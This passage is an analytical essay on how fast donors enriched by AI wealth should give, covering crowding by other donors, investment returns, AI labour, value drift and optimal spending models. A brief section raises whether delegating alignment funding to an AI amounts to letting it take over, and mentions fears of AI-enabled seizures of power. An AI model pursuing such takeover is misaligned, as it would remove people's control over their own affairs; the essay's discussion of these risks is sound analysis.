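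Differences within a field can be just as large. David Manheim, commenting on Kaufman's post, expected Anthropic's wealth to do little for campaigns to pause AI development but to bring an influx of money to research on the inner workings of AI models. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised not to use its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company has separately given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards, so political work will get some new money. But a donor who supports critics of the AI companies could reasonably assume a much smaller rise in F than one who supports technical research.

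### Should large funders already have moved their money?

Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Kaufman's post, doubted that a dollar's value could fall so much in a year. Funders such as Coefficient Giving want to do as much good as they can with all their money, so if a dollar does more good this year than next, they should move money from next year to this one until the difference disappears. In the example, a funder who controlled all of next year's $10 million would move $4.5 million of it to this year, leaving the charity with $5.5 million in each year. The small donor could then give in either year with the same result.

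By this argument, a funder should balance spending so that a dollar now and a dollar later have the same expected value, after allowing for investment growth and the risk that AI arrives first. With a 7% annual return and a timelines factor of 0.6 over four years, the best plan would leave k at 1.27, because 1.31 × 0.6 × 1.27 = 1. This is more than an absence of crowding, because the funder would spend so much now that a dollar in 2030 would do more good than a dollar today, provided that transformative AI had not yet arrived. Anyone who expects a k of 0.1 is claiming that large funders are far from following the best plan or cannot carry it out.

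Funders can't bring forward much of the new money because they don't control it. Suppose only $500,000 of the $10 million a charity will receive next year belongs to someone able to give early. Moving it leaves the charity with $1.5 million this year and $9.5 million next year, and with logarithmic returns the next dollar still does 6.3 times as much good this year as next. The employees' shares are still locked up, and Berger told Asterisk that he expects well under half of the new donors' giving to be guided by organisations like his.

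Funders also did not know how much money was coming. In December 2025, Kaufman quoted a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic, a fifth of what it was worth when it listed less than a year later. Grilo's argument predicts shifts like Coefficient Giving's large increase in its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations. The increase also suggests that the original plan for 2026 was far too low, though Coefficient Giving described it as a one-off surge, according to The Next Web.

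A shortage of grantmakers could keep a funder from spending faster, and some outsiders think this has held back Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety work. Defenders of the equalising argument answer that hiring is spending too, so a sensible funder would have hired more people. That is a fair reply over several years, but a new employee can't become an experienced judge of AI research in a few months. In the meantime, a small donor who already knows of a good project can fund it.

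The objection is therefore strongest where established funders dominate and have anticipated the new money, as in much of global health. It is much weaker in fields like AI safety, where the new money would far exceed all the spending that established funders could bring forward.

### Money that may never come

Effective altruists previously counted on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the movement's leading backers until the exchange collapsed. He later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Dickens, also replying to Kaufman, argued that although the fraud was unusual, people should have expected that a young, fast-growing and unprofitable company might fail. Dickens estimated a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public.

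The listing has settled that question, and only an enormous fall in the share price would now remove the crowding. Yarrow Bouchard, who thought there was a 95% chance that AI was in a bubble, noted that Anthropic's founders would still be very rich if the company's value fell to $100 billion. With the founders owning about 10%, their pledge would then be worth $8 billion, or 36 times what AI safety received in 2025.

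The greater doubt is whether they will give it. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients. Since 2010, many billionaires have made the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth, but two advisers to wealthy technology donors describe the follow-through as underwhelming (Fortune, 2026). Nick Laing, another commenter on Kaufman's post, observed that few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. The company's matching gifts look firmer. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, but they still depend on employees keeping their pledges.

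When there is a chance that other donors' money never comes, the donor should calculate k by averaging the value of a dollar across the possible futures, not the amount of spending. If others' spending is equally likely to rise tenfold or stay the same, and returns are logarithmic, a dollar is worth 0.1 if spending rises and 1 if it doesn't, so k is 0.55. Averaging the spending instead gives a 5.5-fold rise and a k of 0.18, which understates how much that chance raises k.

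Saved money is worth even more if funding shrinks. With a 50% chance of a tenfold rise, a 30% chance of no change and a 20% chance that others' spending halves, k is 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.75. More than half of that comes from the case where spending halves, because a dollar then does twice as much good as today. After FTX collapsed, a donor with savings could have helped the charities that had relied on FTX's funding. But a donor whose savings are in AI shares would have much less to give after an AI crash.

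### How fast organisations can use the money

In PierreChuzeville's model, donors want to spend $6.84 billion on AI safety in 2028, but organisations can responsibly use only $0.92 billion. The unspent money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and 2033 is the first year in which organisations can use a full year's funding.

For that to happen, organisations' capacity has to grow by roughly 49% a year. If it grew from 2028 at only 21% a year, the past growth rate of the technical AI safety workforce, they would not catch up until about 2039, and the backlog at the end of 2032 would be about $27 billion. Higher salaries and more spending on computing power would let organisations increase their spending faster than their headcount, so workforce growth understates how fast capacity could grow, but 49% a year for five years would be hard to sustain.

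A limit like this makes the smooth curve of the crowding formula misleading. Between 2025 and 2028, the money available in the model rises 31-fold, while the money that organisations can use rises 4.2-fold. If F is the money available, the crowding part of k is 0.03 with logarithmic returns and 0.18 with η = 0.5. If F is the money that organisations actually use, it is 0.24 and 0.49 respectively. The second pair matches the definition of F as spending, but it ignores that an extra dollar in 2028 would join a queue of money that donors already can't place. If that dollar waited until 2033, and AI has a 50% chance of arriving in any seven-year period, there would be only a 61% chance of spending it before AI arrives.

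Outside AI safety, charities may be able to absorb more money than donors imagine. Ransohoff thinks a charitable sector that already handles $600 billion a year could take another $50 billion without much trouble, but it may not have $50 billion worth of projects that these particular donors want. One reader of the essay calculated that $50 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000 a year, in a country where most charities run on less than $500,000.

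Cash transfers can absorb especially large sums, because a charity can give money to another poor family without inventing a new programme. Charities still have to prepare to expand, and KSL reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has secured investment to build a supply chain for many more phones. Once such a programme is running, the value of an extra dollar should fall slowly, so other donors' money should reduce the value of a gift less in global poverty than in AI safety.

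A shortage of staff also weakens the case for giving early, because it limits what a charity can do with money now as well as later. If the charity in Kaufman's example could use only half of the second $100,000 this year and had to keep the rest until next year, giving the whole sum now would do about five times as much good as waiting, instead of 8.7 times. An organisation that cannot find anyone else to hire gains nothing from early money unless it can use the money to fix that problem.

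### When early money changes what others give

The crowding formula treats other people's spending as fixed, but an early grant can change how much they spend. For example, a successful pilot may attract other donors. If each dollar given now drew in another 50 cents in 2030, some of the good done by that 50 cents should count toward the value of the early dollar. But with a k of 0.1, the extra 50 cents would do only as much good as 5 cents today. Attracting money is least valuable when a lot is coming anyway. A grant that improves how well others spend their money, as training researchers may do, keeps its value much better.

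Giving early can also displace other donors' money. If Coefficient Giving would have filled a charity's funding gap this year, a small donor who fills it first in effect gives the money to Coefficient Giving. Kaufman regretted not giving more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, because a small donor's money made a bigger difference then.

### Why a large gift needs the whole curve

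A very large gift is itself part of the spending that pushes returns down. With logarithmic returns, a gift of D to a field where others spend F does a total amount of good proportional to

**ln((F + D)/F)**

For any other η, the total is ((F + D)^(1−η) − F^(1−η))/(1−η). The table assumes logarithmic returns in a field where others spend $100 million now and $500 million later. It leaves out investment growth and the risk that AI arrives.

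| Size of gift | Good done now | Good done later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.010 | 0.002 | 5.0 |
| $100 million | 0.69 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| $1 billion | 2.40 | 1.10 | 2.2 |

The first dollar does five times as much good now as later. If we assumed the same advantage for every dollar of a $1 billion gift, we would estimate the gain from giving it now instead of later at 8 units, about six times the true gain of 1.3.

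Moving the whole billion is also not the best choice. Once the donor has moved $700 million, total spending is $800 million at both dates, and moving more would take money from the year where it does more good. Moving $700 million does 2.55 units of good in all, against 2.40 for moving everything. The best split makes the two totals equal for any η above zero, so the donor can choose it without knowing η, and needs η only to work out how much the choice is worth.

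The top of the curve is mostly guesswork. To spend a $1 billion gift in one year, a field that spends $100 million a year would have to spend eleven times as much, and estimates of η based on ordinary budget changes don't cover an increase that large. Grantees would probably save most of the money and spend it over several years. The good it did would then depend on their spending schedule as much as on when the donor gave.

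## Investment returns, AI labour and learning as reasons to wait

Crowding makes each later dollar less effective, but a donor who waits may have far more dollars and may be able to buy things that nobody can buy today. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson made this case for large donors on Forethought's podcast in July 2026, describing it as early-stage research. At the end of November, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page still listed no paper on the subject, so the public case consists of that conversation, an October follow-up and the parts of a draft that Manifund has reported.

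### The case for spending during an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Davidson think that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their investment, because markets don't seem to have priced in what AI will do. A donor who accepts this needs few other reasons to wait. If money grows tenfold, waiting does more good unless the good each dollar does falls by more than 90% in the meantime, and with hundredfold growth that threshold rises to 99%.

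For the project with a k of 0.14 in the discussion of crowding, a timelines factor of 0.6 means that a dollar given later does 8.4% as much good as a dollar given today. Waiting therefore does 0.84 times as much good as giving now if the money grows tenfold, and 8.4 times as much if it grows a hundredfold.

The next premise is that AGI's arrival is not a deadline for giving. MacAskill and Davidson expect an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, and they think donors can still spend money well during it. In the formula, this means w is above 1.

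They also expect AI workers to remove hiring as the main obstacle to charities' growth. An organisation today has to find, train and manage people before it can do more. If AI systems could fully replace those people, it could expand about as fast as it could buy computing time. Thinking would also become cheaper relative to other things. MacAskill and Davidson foresee a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions.

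They suggest buying research in fields that might otherwise fall behind, by having AI researchers work on biodefence, information security and the inner workings of AI models. They also mention neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. Another aim would be to keep superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice from being limited to a small elite.

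They conclude that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion. MacAskill still sees opportunities worth funding today, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, partly because someone with $10,000 can put all of it into those opportunities, while a foundation with $10 billion would exhaust them and have most of its money left.

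### Could AI investments grow tenfold?

Dickens expects a return of 5% a year, which would turn a dollar into $1.22 over four years. A commenter suggested a range of 50% to 100% a year for specialist AI funds, which would turn it into $5.06 to $16. If the median timeline is seven years, money is useless after arrival, and k is 0.5, then with a 5% return, waiting four years is worth about 0.41 times as much as giving now. With a 50% return it is worth about 1.7 times as much, and with a 100% return about 5.4 times. Dickens is right that 5% hardly matters, but the commenter's rates would make waiting better than giving now.

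The forecasts of tenfold and hundredfold growth are hard to judge without a date.

| Length of wait | Yearly return for tenfold growth | Yearly return for hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 78% | 216% |
| 7 years | 39% | 93% |
| 10 years | 26% | 58% |

A reader of Manifund's reply to MacAskill thought it was too good to be true that one could easily earn outsized returns while limiting losses. If that were possible, the reader wrote, everyone in a position to do it should launch a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. This is the usual argument for efficient markets, and it has force because professional investors can read the same AI forecasts as donors.

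Recent history gives more support to MacAskill's view. Anthropic's value rose in less than a year from $300 billion to the $1.5 trillion that KSL reports for its listing, though most donors could not buy the shares.

Past gains also leave less room for future ones. Suppose Anthropic will one day be worth $15 trillion. Ignoring any new shares it issues, an investor who bought at $300 billion would make 50 times their money, one who bought at the listing price would make 10 times, and one who bought at the 4 December share price would make 6.6 times. A hundredfold gain from the listing price would require a value of $150 trillion, nearly five times the yearly output of the United States. An economy transformed by AI might support that, but a donor who wants a hundredfold return in a few years would probably need smaller companies, or options that pay out only if prices rise a long way. A bet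 with a 10% chance of a hundredfold return and a 90% chance of losing everything has an expected return of tenfold, even though the donor would most likely end up with nothing.

A donor unsure whom to believe could put 80% weight on Dickens's 5% annual return and 20% on a 50% annual return. The money would then grow by an expected factor of 1.98 over four years, or about 19% a year. Most of that expected growth comes from the 50% return, even though it is the less likely of the two.

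### Other donors hold the same shares

Manifund accepts that AI investments could do very well. But it points out that people who expect transformative AI mostly own such investments already, and it doubts that many donors both expect a singularity in 2029 and keep their money in cash. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other people are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share will be about 1%. If impact is proportional to that share, waiting loses 98% of the impact.

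The tenfold return doesn't affect this result, because growth that all donors share cancels out. If AI shares didn't rise and other donors' $100 billion a year still arrived, the original $1 billion would again be about 1% of the total. The whole loss comes from money that other donors intend to give but haven't yet been able to.

The $100 billion is at the top of current estimates. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives a range of $50 billion to $100 billion a year over the next few years. In Ransohoff's high scenario, a waiting donor's AI shares have doubled, but giving by other donors has grown by a factor of about 2.7 because they also spend faster. If returns to giving are logarithmic, the waiting donor's doubled gift does about a quarter less good than the original gift would have done.

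Manifund's example suits a small field best, since it assumes that other donors give only $1 billion this year. It also assumes that returns diminish quickly. If they diminish more slowly, with η at 0.5, the delayed gift does 38% as much good as the early one. Finally, the example treats 1% of a year's funding as equally valuable in any year. If decisions made during an intelligence explosion matter fifty times as much as this year's, 1% of the funding at that time does as much good as half of this year's funding.

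### When the average return misleads

The link between AI returns, early arrival and other donors' wealth also affects which investments a waiting donor should hold.

Suppose two futures are equally likely over the next four years. In the boom, an AI fund grows sixfold, other donors' giving rises tenfold, and there is a 50% chance that AI arrives and makes money useless. In the bust, the AI fund loses 80%, other donors' giving halves, and AI doesn't arrive. A donor could invest in the AI fund or in a cautious fund, which grows by 50% in the boom and 10% in the bust. Returns to giving are logarithmic, and giving now is worth 1.

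| | Boom | Bust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor, AI fund | 6 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Growth factor, cautious fund | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Good done by each later dollar | 0.05 | 2 | 1.025 |
| Value of waiting, AI fund | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Value of waiting, cautious fund | 0.075 | 2.2 | 1.14 |

Waiting with the AI fund is worth 0.35, not the 3.2 obtained by multiplying the averages, because the fund is large when a dollar does little good and nearly empty when a dollar does a lot. The cautious fund has less than half the average growth, yet waiting with it does slightly more good than giving now. Relying on the average return would therefore mislead the donor about both what to invest in and when to give.

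MacAskill would presumably object to valuing a dollar in the boom at 0.05. If AI labour raised that value above 0.27, waiting with the AI fund would beat giving now, and above 0.40 it would also beat waiting with the cautious fund. Waiting with the cautious fund beats giving now only if a bust is fairly likely. If the chance of a boom is 80%, waiting is worth 0.50 with the cautious fund and 0.32 with the AI fund, both less than giving now, so the donor should give now.

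Average returns can also mislead large donors. An investment that is equally likely to double or halve each year grows by 25% a year on average, but someone who has one good year and one bad year ends up where they started. For a small donor in a field with plenty of other money, the average is the right measure as long as the investment's returns are unrelated to other donors' wealth. But if a donor supplies nearly all of a field's money and returns to giving are logarithmic, doubling the money adds as much good as halving it takes away, so the investment adds no good on average. This matters for MacAskill's advice, which is aimed at large donors. Denkenberger, a commenter on Manifund's post, remarked that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast.

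### Buying AI labour

Even if investment returns are lower than hoped, cheap AI labour might still be a reason to wait, but the strength of that reason depends on how completely AI workers can replace people.

Suppose an AI system does a researcher's work at a tenth of the cost. If it can do the whole job, a dollar buys ten times as much research. If it can do only 80% of the job and people have to do the rest, the cost falls to 28% of the original, and a dollar buys 3.6 times as much. If organisations then compete for the same few people and their salaries triple, the cost rises to 68% of the original, and a dollar buys only 1.5 times as much.

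A columnist in the Taipei Times (2024) expected people to remain important for this reason. He or she predicted that individuals or very small groups would run entire think tanks and research centres by directing AIs, and that people who were very good at this would become about ten times as productive. The columnist wanted philanthropists to support such people, but saw no simple or obvious way to measure the skill. A donor who agrees has a reason to start early, because a few years of small grants would show who has it.

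Manifund similarly argues that AI can't yet replace people completely but can already do many tasks, so donors should expand its use for good purposes now, while people still have some control over it.

Other donors will also be able to buy cheap AI labour. Suppose everyone can buy ten times as much research per dollar, and each doubling of the total amount of research does the same amount of good. An extra dollar then buys ten times as much work, but the field already has ten times as much, so the dollar does the same good as before. If returns diminish more slowly, with η at 0.5, it does about three times as much good. If nobody else in the field has started using AI, it does ten times as much. The benefit of waiting for cheap AI labour therefore depends heavily on other funders adopting it slowly. MacAskill and Davidson expect large institutions to adapt slowly, but donors who made their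 money at AI companies may adapt as fast as anyone.

Outdated laws might create some unusually cost-effective giving opportunities. MacAskill and Davidson argue that the patent system would stop making sense once cognitive labour was abundant. A patent usually gives an inventor about twenty years of exclusive use, and if research ran ten times as fast, those twenty years would see as much progress as two centuries at today's pace. A donor might do a great deal of good by paying for AI systems to develop inventions and making those inventions free to use.

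However, the best systems may not be for sale, because a company whose AI is speeding up its own research has a reason to use it for that. Donors would also be bidding against businesses for computing power. Some useful work also takes time no matter how many researchers there are. Denkenberger's examples are growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

### Will money still have influence?

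Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". In the passage that Denkenberger quotes, Mowshowitz argues that money given later will do little. By then, people may be dead or have collectively lost. If things are instead going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to make a difference will have passed. He would spend philanthropic money as quickly as possible on making the AI transition go well. He doesn't object to hedging across futures, but he thinks investing in AI to give more later is a bad bet, partly because the investment may bring the danger sooner.

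The worry about speeding up AI applies more to buying new shares, which funds the company directly, than to buying shares from another investor. Buying from another investor gives the company no money, though higher share prices make it easier for the company to raise more.

Mowshowitz's main argument doesn't address the period in which MacAskill wants to spend, after AI labour becomes useful but before the outcome is settled. A prepared foundation could do a lot in that period if it lasts three years, but after three months the foundation might still be signing contracts.

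Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply and disagrees with MacAskill, offered a more sympathetic explanation of the dispute. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some possible futures are enormously better than others. Aiming for the best ones can then be worth more than preventing extinction, and how to aim for them may be clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is 20% as good as the best one. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.2% of the best future's value. Raising the average quality of surviving futures from 20% to 21% gains 0.8%, four times as much. If surviving futures were already 90% as good as the best on average, the two improvements would be worth about the same. The Forethought contributors put the chance of a near-best future at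 27% and 7%, assuming AI research is automated in 2035 and nobody loses control of AI. Those estimates are much closer to the first case.

A wide spread makes the later period important, but donors must still be able to affect it, and Manifund doubts that they will be. MacAskill suggests that a donor might have "some aligned AI" run a foundation, and Manifund asks whether giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment is just letting it take over.

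The objection is most serious for alignment work. A donor can safely delegate this work to an AI only when somebody knows how to make an AI trustworthy, and the donation was meant to pay for finding that out. Work on population ethics or wider access to AI advice doesn't have this problem, because it can wait until others have solved alignment.

MacAskill's earlier work also gives reasons to spend early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked which challenges people can leave to aligned superintelligence, and separately discussed challenges that arise early and windows of opportunity that close early. Their list of challenges includes new ways to concentrate power. A donor who fears that a government or company will use AI to seize control can't wait for AI labour to become abundant, because whoever attempts it would probably have that labour first.

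In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor later discussed how donors might spend money after superintelligence exists. If there are good ways to spend it then, w could stay high for longer than MacAskill's critics expect.

### Five per cent or half

A donor with $1 billion in August 2026 would give about $15 million a year to reach MacAskill's 5% before the end of 2029, and $90–150 million a year to reach Manifund's 30–50%.

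The share a donor gives early changes early spending proportionally far more than later spending. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and whatever they don't give early grows tenfold. Giving 5% early leaves $9.5 billion for later, while giving 50% leaves $5 billion. A donor who gives 5% instead of 50% therefore gives a tenth as much early and has 1.9 times as much to give later.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on η. In a simple case, one donor supplies all of a field's money both before and after 2030, and there is no risk that the money becomes useless. With logarithmic returns, the growth factor doesn't affect the best split, because multiplying the later money by ten adds the same amount of good however the donor divides it. The best split depends only on the relative importance of the two periods. The donor should spend half the money early if they are equally important, 30%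 if the later period is 2.3 times as important, and 5% if it is nineteen times as important.

With η at 0.5, growth matters a great deal. If the two periods are equally important and money grows tenfold, the best share to give early is 9%. People who agree about AI shares and the importance of each period could therefore reach either MacAskill's end of the range or Manifund's by assuming different values of η, which nobody has measured.

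Manifund also argues that donors could easily spend more now. It mentions election spending, and suggests buying Hampshire College, a small college in Massachusetts, or giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, which lets individuals choose the grants. Manifund would benefit directly from the last suggestion. These examples show that donors could easily spend money quickly, but MacAskill's figure of hundreds of millions a year is for money spent well. For example, adding $100 million to the $20 billion spent on the 2026 election would have increased the total by 0.5%.

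Neither 5% nor 50% works as advice for every donor at once. AI founders, employees and foundations have pledged roughly $600 billion. If they all gave 5% of it before 2030, they would give $30 billion, or nearly $9 billion a year, which is many times what MacAskill thinks donors can spend well now. If they all gave half, they would give $300 billion, and much of it would have to go to causes that can absorb very large sums, such as global poverty. A donor who expects the others to wait has more reason to give early.

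### Learning before giving

*Option value* is what a donor gains by being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose one of two programmes does 3 units of good per dollar and the other does 1, and nobody yet knows which is which. A donor who gives now does 2 units of good per dollar on average. If evidence next year will identify the better programme correctly three times out of four, a donor who waits does 2.5 units, or 25% more. The evidence has this value only if it could change the donor's choice.

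In a LessWrong commenter's example, waiting a year would require a 70% return to be worthwhile, but only 40% after accounting for the chance of being wiser next year. This implies that a year of learning makes each dollar do about 21% more good, since 1.7/1.4 is about 1.21. That is a large gain, though slightly smaller than in the example of the two programmes.

It would be a mistake to assume that learning continues at 21% a year, which would make a dollar do more than twice as much good after four years. If the donor learns enough in the first year to do 21% more good per dollar, and nothing afterwards, the annual return needed over the four years only falls from 70% to 62%.

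A donor who waits can still learn from watching the world, without spending anything. But donors also learn by making grants, and Manifund gives this as one of its reasons for giving more now. A small donor can learn much of this by reading about other people's grants, but a foundation that will eventually have to give away billions also needs to find out whether its own staff can judge projects.

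MacAskill worries that the whole case for waiting may fail if expanding philanthropy well depends on lessons that people can learn only one after another in the real world. Suppose a round of grants takes fifteen months to produce results and three more to analyse. A foundation that starts in 2026 can finish two rounds before 2030. Unlimited AI labour could remove the three months of analysis, but the next round would still take fifteen months.

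A small programme of early grants can pay for itself through learning alone. If a donor with $1 billion spends $50 million now and the results make the other $950 million 10% more effective, that is worth $95 million of giving, even if the early grants achieve nothing else. This reasoning fits MacAskill's 5% quite well. Manifund needs the stronger claim that the next few hundred million dollars of grants would also teach the donor a lot or do a lot of good directly.

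Coefficient Giving is one of the few large funders with a long record in AI. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, its CEO, Alexander Berger, thinks its early AI bets "have aged really well". Berger is judging his own organisation's grants, and his assessment doesn't show what the same money would have done if Coefficient Giving had invested it. It does suggest that a funder can spot good AI projects some years before most other donors are interested.

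Manifund doubts that donors can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones. It cites MacKenzie Scott as someone who has done so. She has given away billions since her divorce from Amazon's founder, but Manifund offers no evidence about how well her grants turned out.

### Value drift and irreversible mistakes

A donor who plans to give in 2030 may want different things by then, a risk known as *value drift*. Dickens once estimated the rate for individuals at 10% a year, which implies a 66% chance that the donor still holds to the plan after four years. Investments would have to return 11% a year just to offset this. Dickens used a rate of 0.5% for institutions, which implies a 98% chance. By these rough figures, an individual determined to wait could raise the expected value of the money by about half by putting it in a durable institution at the start.

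For very rich donors, the problem may be never getting round to giving, rather than drift. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He does expect the dangers and promise of AI to make the new donors act with more urgency. But someone who keeps a fortune in AI shares while waiting also has a growing financial interest in AI companies' success, which might make it harder to fund the companies' critics or support rules that would lower the share price.

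MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors bind themselves by irrevocably giving their philanthropic money to independent foundations with constitutions. In October, MacAskill and Taylor went further, arguing that wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving to other people.

Binding the money also limits what donors can do with what they learn. A foundation whose constitution restricts it to technical AI safety can't switch to biodefence in 2029 if that turns out to be more urgent. If the constitution lets trustees fund whatever does the most good, they can switch, but they could also justify almost anything else. A donor who waits mainly to learn has to give trustees that freedom, while one who fears drift has to withhold most of it.

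MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that overspending could attract grifters or distort a field. The risk is greatest when a foundation tries to give many times its usual budget in a year or two. Researchers may abandon good projects for well-funded bad ones, and the field's reputation can suffer for years. Giving too early can do the same kind of damage, but it usually involves less money and leaves more time to notice the problem.

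Waiting too long is a harder mistake to correct than giving too early. A donor who gives away 30% of a fund in 2026 and regrets it can spend the other 70% differently. But if the donor keeps the whole fund and finds in 2029 that the important decisions have already been made, there may be no good way to use the money, even if it has grown tenfold.

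## Models that choose a whole spending schedule

Comparing a gift of 5% of a fund early with a gift of half of it treats the future as only two periods. Real donors decide every year, and each year's gift affects both how much good another dollar would do that year and how much money is left for later. A model that looks for the best schedule as a whole is therefore better.

The best schedule is also a standard for judging a single gift. On that schedule, moving a dollar to a different time gains nothing, so any gain from giving earlier measures how far existing plans are from the best schedule.

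### The patient philanthropist

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) starts with the simplest case, a single funder who has a fixed sum, earns a constant return r, and discounts later spending at a constant yearly rate δ. This rate can include the risk that money becomes useless. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces the solution to Ramsey's 1928 model.

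The solution follows from the rule that G·q·k equals 1 on the best schedule. Suppose the funder spends x₀ now and x in year t. A dollar kept until year t grows to e^(rt) dollars, each of which keeps e^(−δt) of its usefulness. (The rates in this model compound continuously.) Because returns diminish, each of those dollars does (x/x₀)^(−η) times as much good as a dollar now. If the three factors multiply to 1, then

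x = x₀ · e^((r − δ)t/η)

so spending grows at a constant rate of (r − δ)/η. A funder who spends the same share of the fund every year has a fund that grows at r minus that share, and the yearly gifts grow at the same rate. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

**yearly share = r − (r − δ)/η**

With a 7% return, a 2% discount rate and η at 1.25, the funder should spend 3% of the fund each year. A $100 million fund would give $3 million a year at first and about $3.5 million a year after four years. Over those four years, G is 1.32, q is 0.92 and k is 0.82, and their product is 1.

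We can include AI by adding its yearly chance of arrival to δ. The table assumes that this chance is constant and that money is worthless after AI arrives.

| η | Yearly share without AI | With a seven-year median | With a three-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no best schedule | 17% | 43% |
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 25% |
| 1.25 | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 9% | 16% |

The first row has no best schedule without AI because returns diminish so slowly that waiting longer always does more good. With a seven-year timeline, the best schedule is to spend a sixth of the fund every year.

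Suppose a funder with η = 1.25 has been spending 3% a year and then adopts the seven-year timeline. If it keeps spending 3%, G·q·k over four years is now 0.67, so bringing a dollar forward gains 0.33. If it raises spending to 8% a year, the gain from bringing another dollar forward falls to 0.14, and at 11% the gain is zero.

Trammell measures how bad a spending rate is by the share of the fund that a funder would give up to switch to the best rate. When the best rate is 11% a year, spending 3% is as bad as losing 47% of the fund, while spending 8% is only as bad as losing 5%. Donors therefore need to get close to the best rate, but gain little from working out whether it is 10% or 12%.

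### When other funders are in more of a hurry

Trammell mainly studies what happens when several funders support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. A patient funder then has a reason to spend nothing at first, because the others are already spending more than the patient funder thinks wise.

Suppose the patient funder wants 3% of all the money in the field to be spent each year, and the other funders spend 10% of their own money each year whatever anyone else does. The patient funder should wait until the others have spent so much that their yearly spending is only 3% of what remains in the field, including the patient funder's untouched savings. That takes eight and a half years if the two sides start with equal sums, and thirty years if the others start with nine times as much.

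This is why Trammell objects to laws that force charitable funds to pay out quickly, such as the American rule that foundations must disburse at least 5% of their assets each year. For a very patient funder who holds a tiny share of a field's money, such a minimum can be almost as costly as having the whole fund confiscated, because nearly all the fund's value came from being able to spend after everyone else had finished. This result depends on an infinite horizon. If the median timeline for AI is seven years, a thirty-year wait has only a 5% chance of ending before AI arrives.

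In Trammell's model, the less patient funder pays for everything at first, then runs out of money, and the more patient funder takes over. Short timelines can also make a donor the less patient one, because a higher chance of AI's arrival raises δ.

A donor with the seven-year timeline might hold a tenth of a field's money while the other donors ignore AI and discount at 2%. Under Trammell's formula with η at 1.25, the donor should spend everything in less than two years, because the others hold back until the donor's money is gone. If the others keep spending 3% a year regardless, the donor should spread the money over about nine years. In both cases, the donor should spend faster than the 11% a year that would be best for a sole funder.

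### Dickens's decade-by-decade model

Trammell's formula assumes that money does good when it is spent. Safety research may work differently, since its value may depend on whether enough of it exists when AI arrives. Dickens built a model around that idea in 2021.

In the model, all donors to AI safety act as one and decide once a decade how much to spend on research and how much to invest. The arrival date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe both follow log-normal distributions. If the donors have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the value of the remaining money is proportional to its logarithm. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

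| Median arrival of AGI | Best spending |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 (about 30 years away) | peaks at about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In Dickens's model, shorter timelines favour faster spending, but the rates are very low. By comparison, Trammell's formula gives about 9% a year with a ten-year median timeline, a 2% discount rate for other risks and logarithmic returns. Much of the difference is probably because money left over when AGI arrives keeps its value in Dickens's model if AGI is safe. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. The rule Dickens published in 2026 also treats money as worthless after AGI arrives, and gives first-year spending of about 20% with a seven-year median.

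The model is too coarse to compare spending in 2026 with spending in 2030, because both fall in the same decade. It also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. Dickens made these simplifications so that a computer could find the best schedule, and meant the model only as a rough check.

Dickens also tried a version of the model with people in place of money, where each person can either do research or recruit and train others. If the workforce can grow by 20% a year and the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, this version implies that everyone should work on expanding the field until 2050. Anyone who takes seriously a 50% chance of AGI before then would find that hard to accept, and Dickens wasn't sure the model handled the question correctly.

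### Money, research and influence

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2022. It again has a single funder, who controls all the money meant for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. But this funder can change spending continuously and buy two things, research and influence. *Research* includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. *Influence* is the ability to affect what AI developers do, through personal connections or laws.

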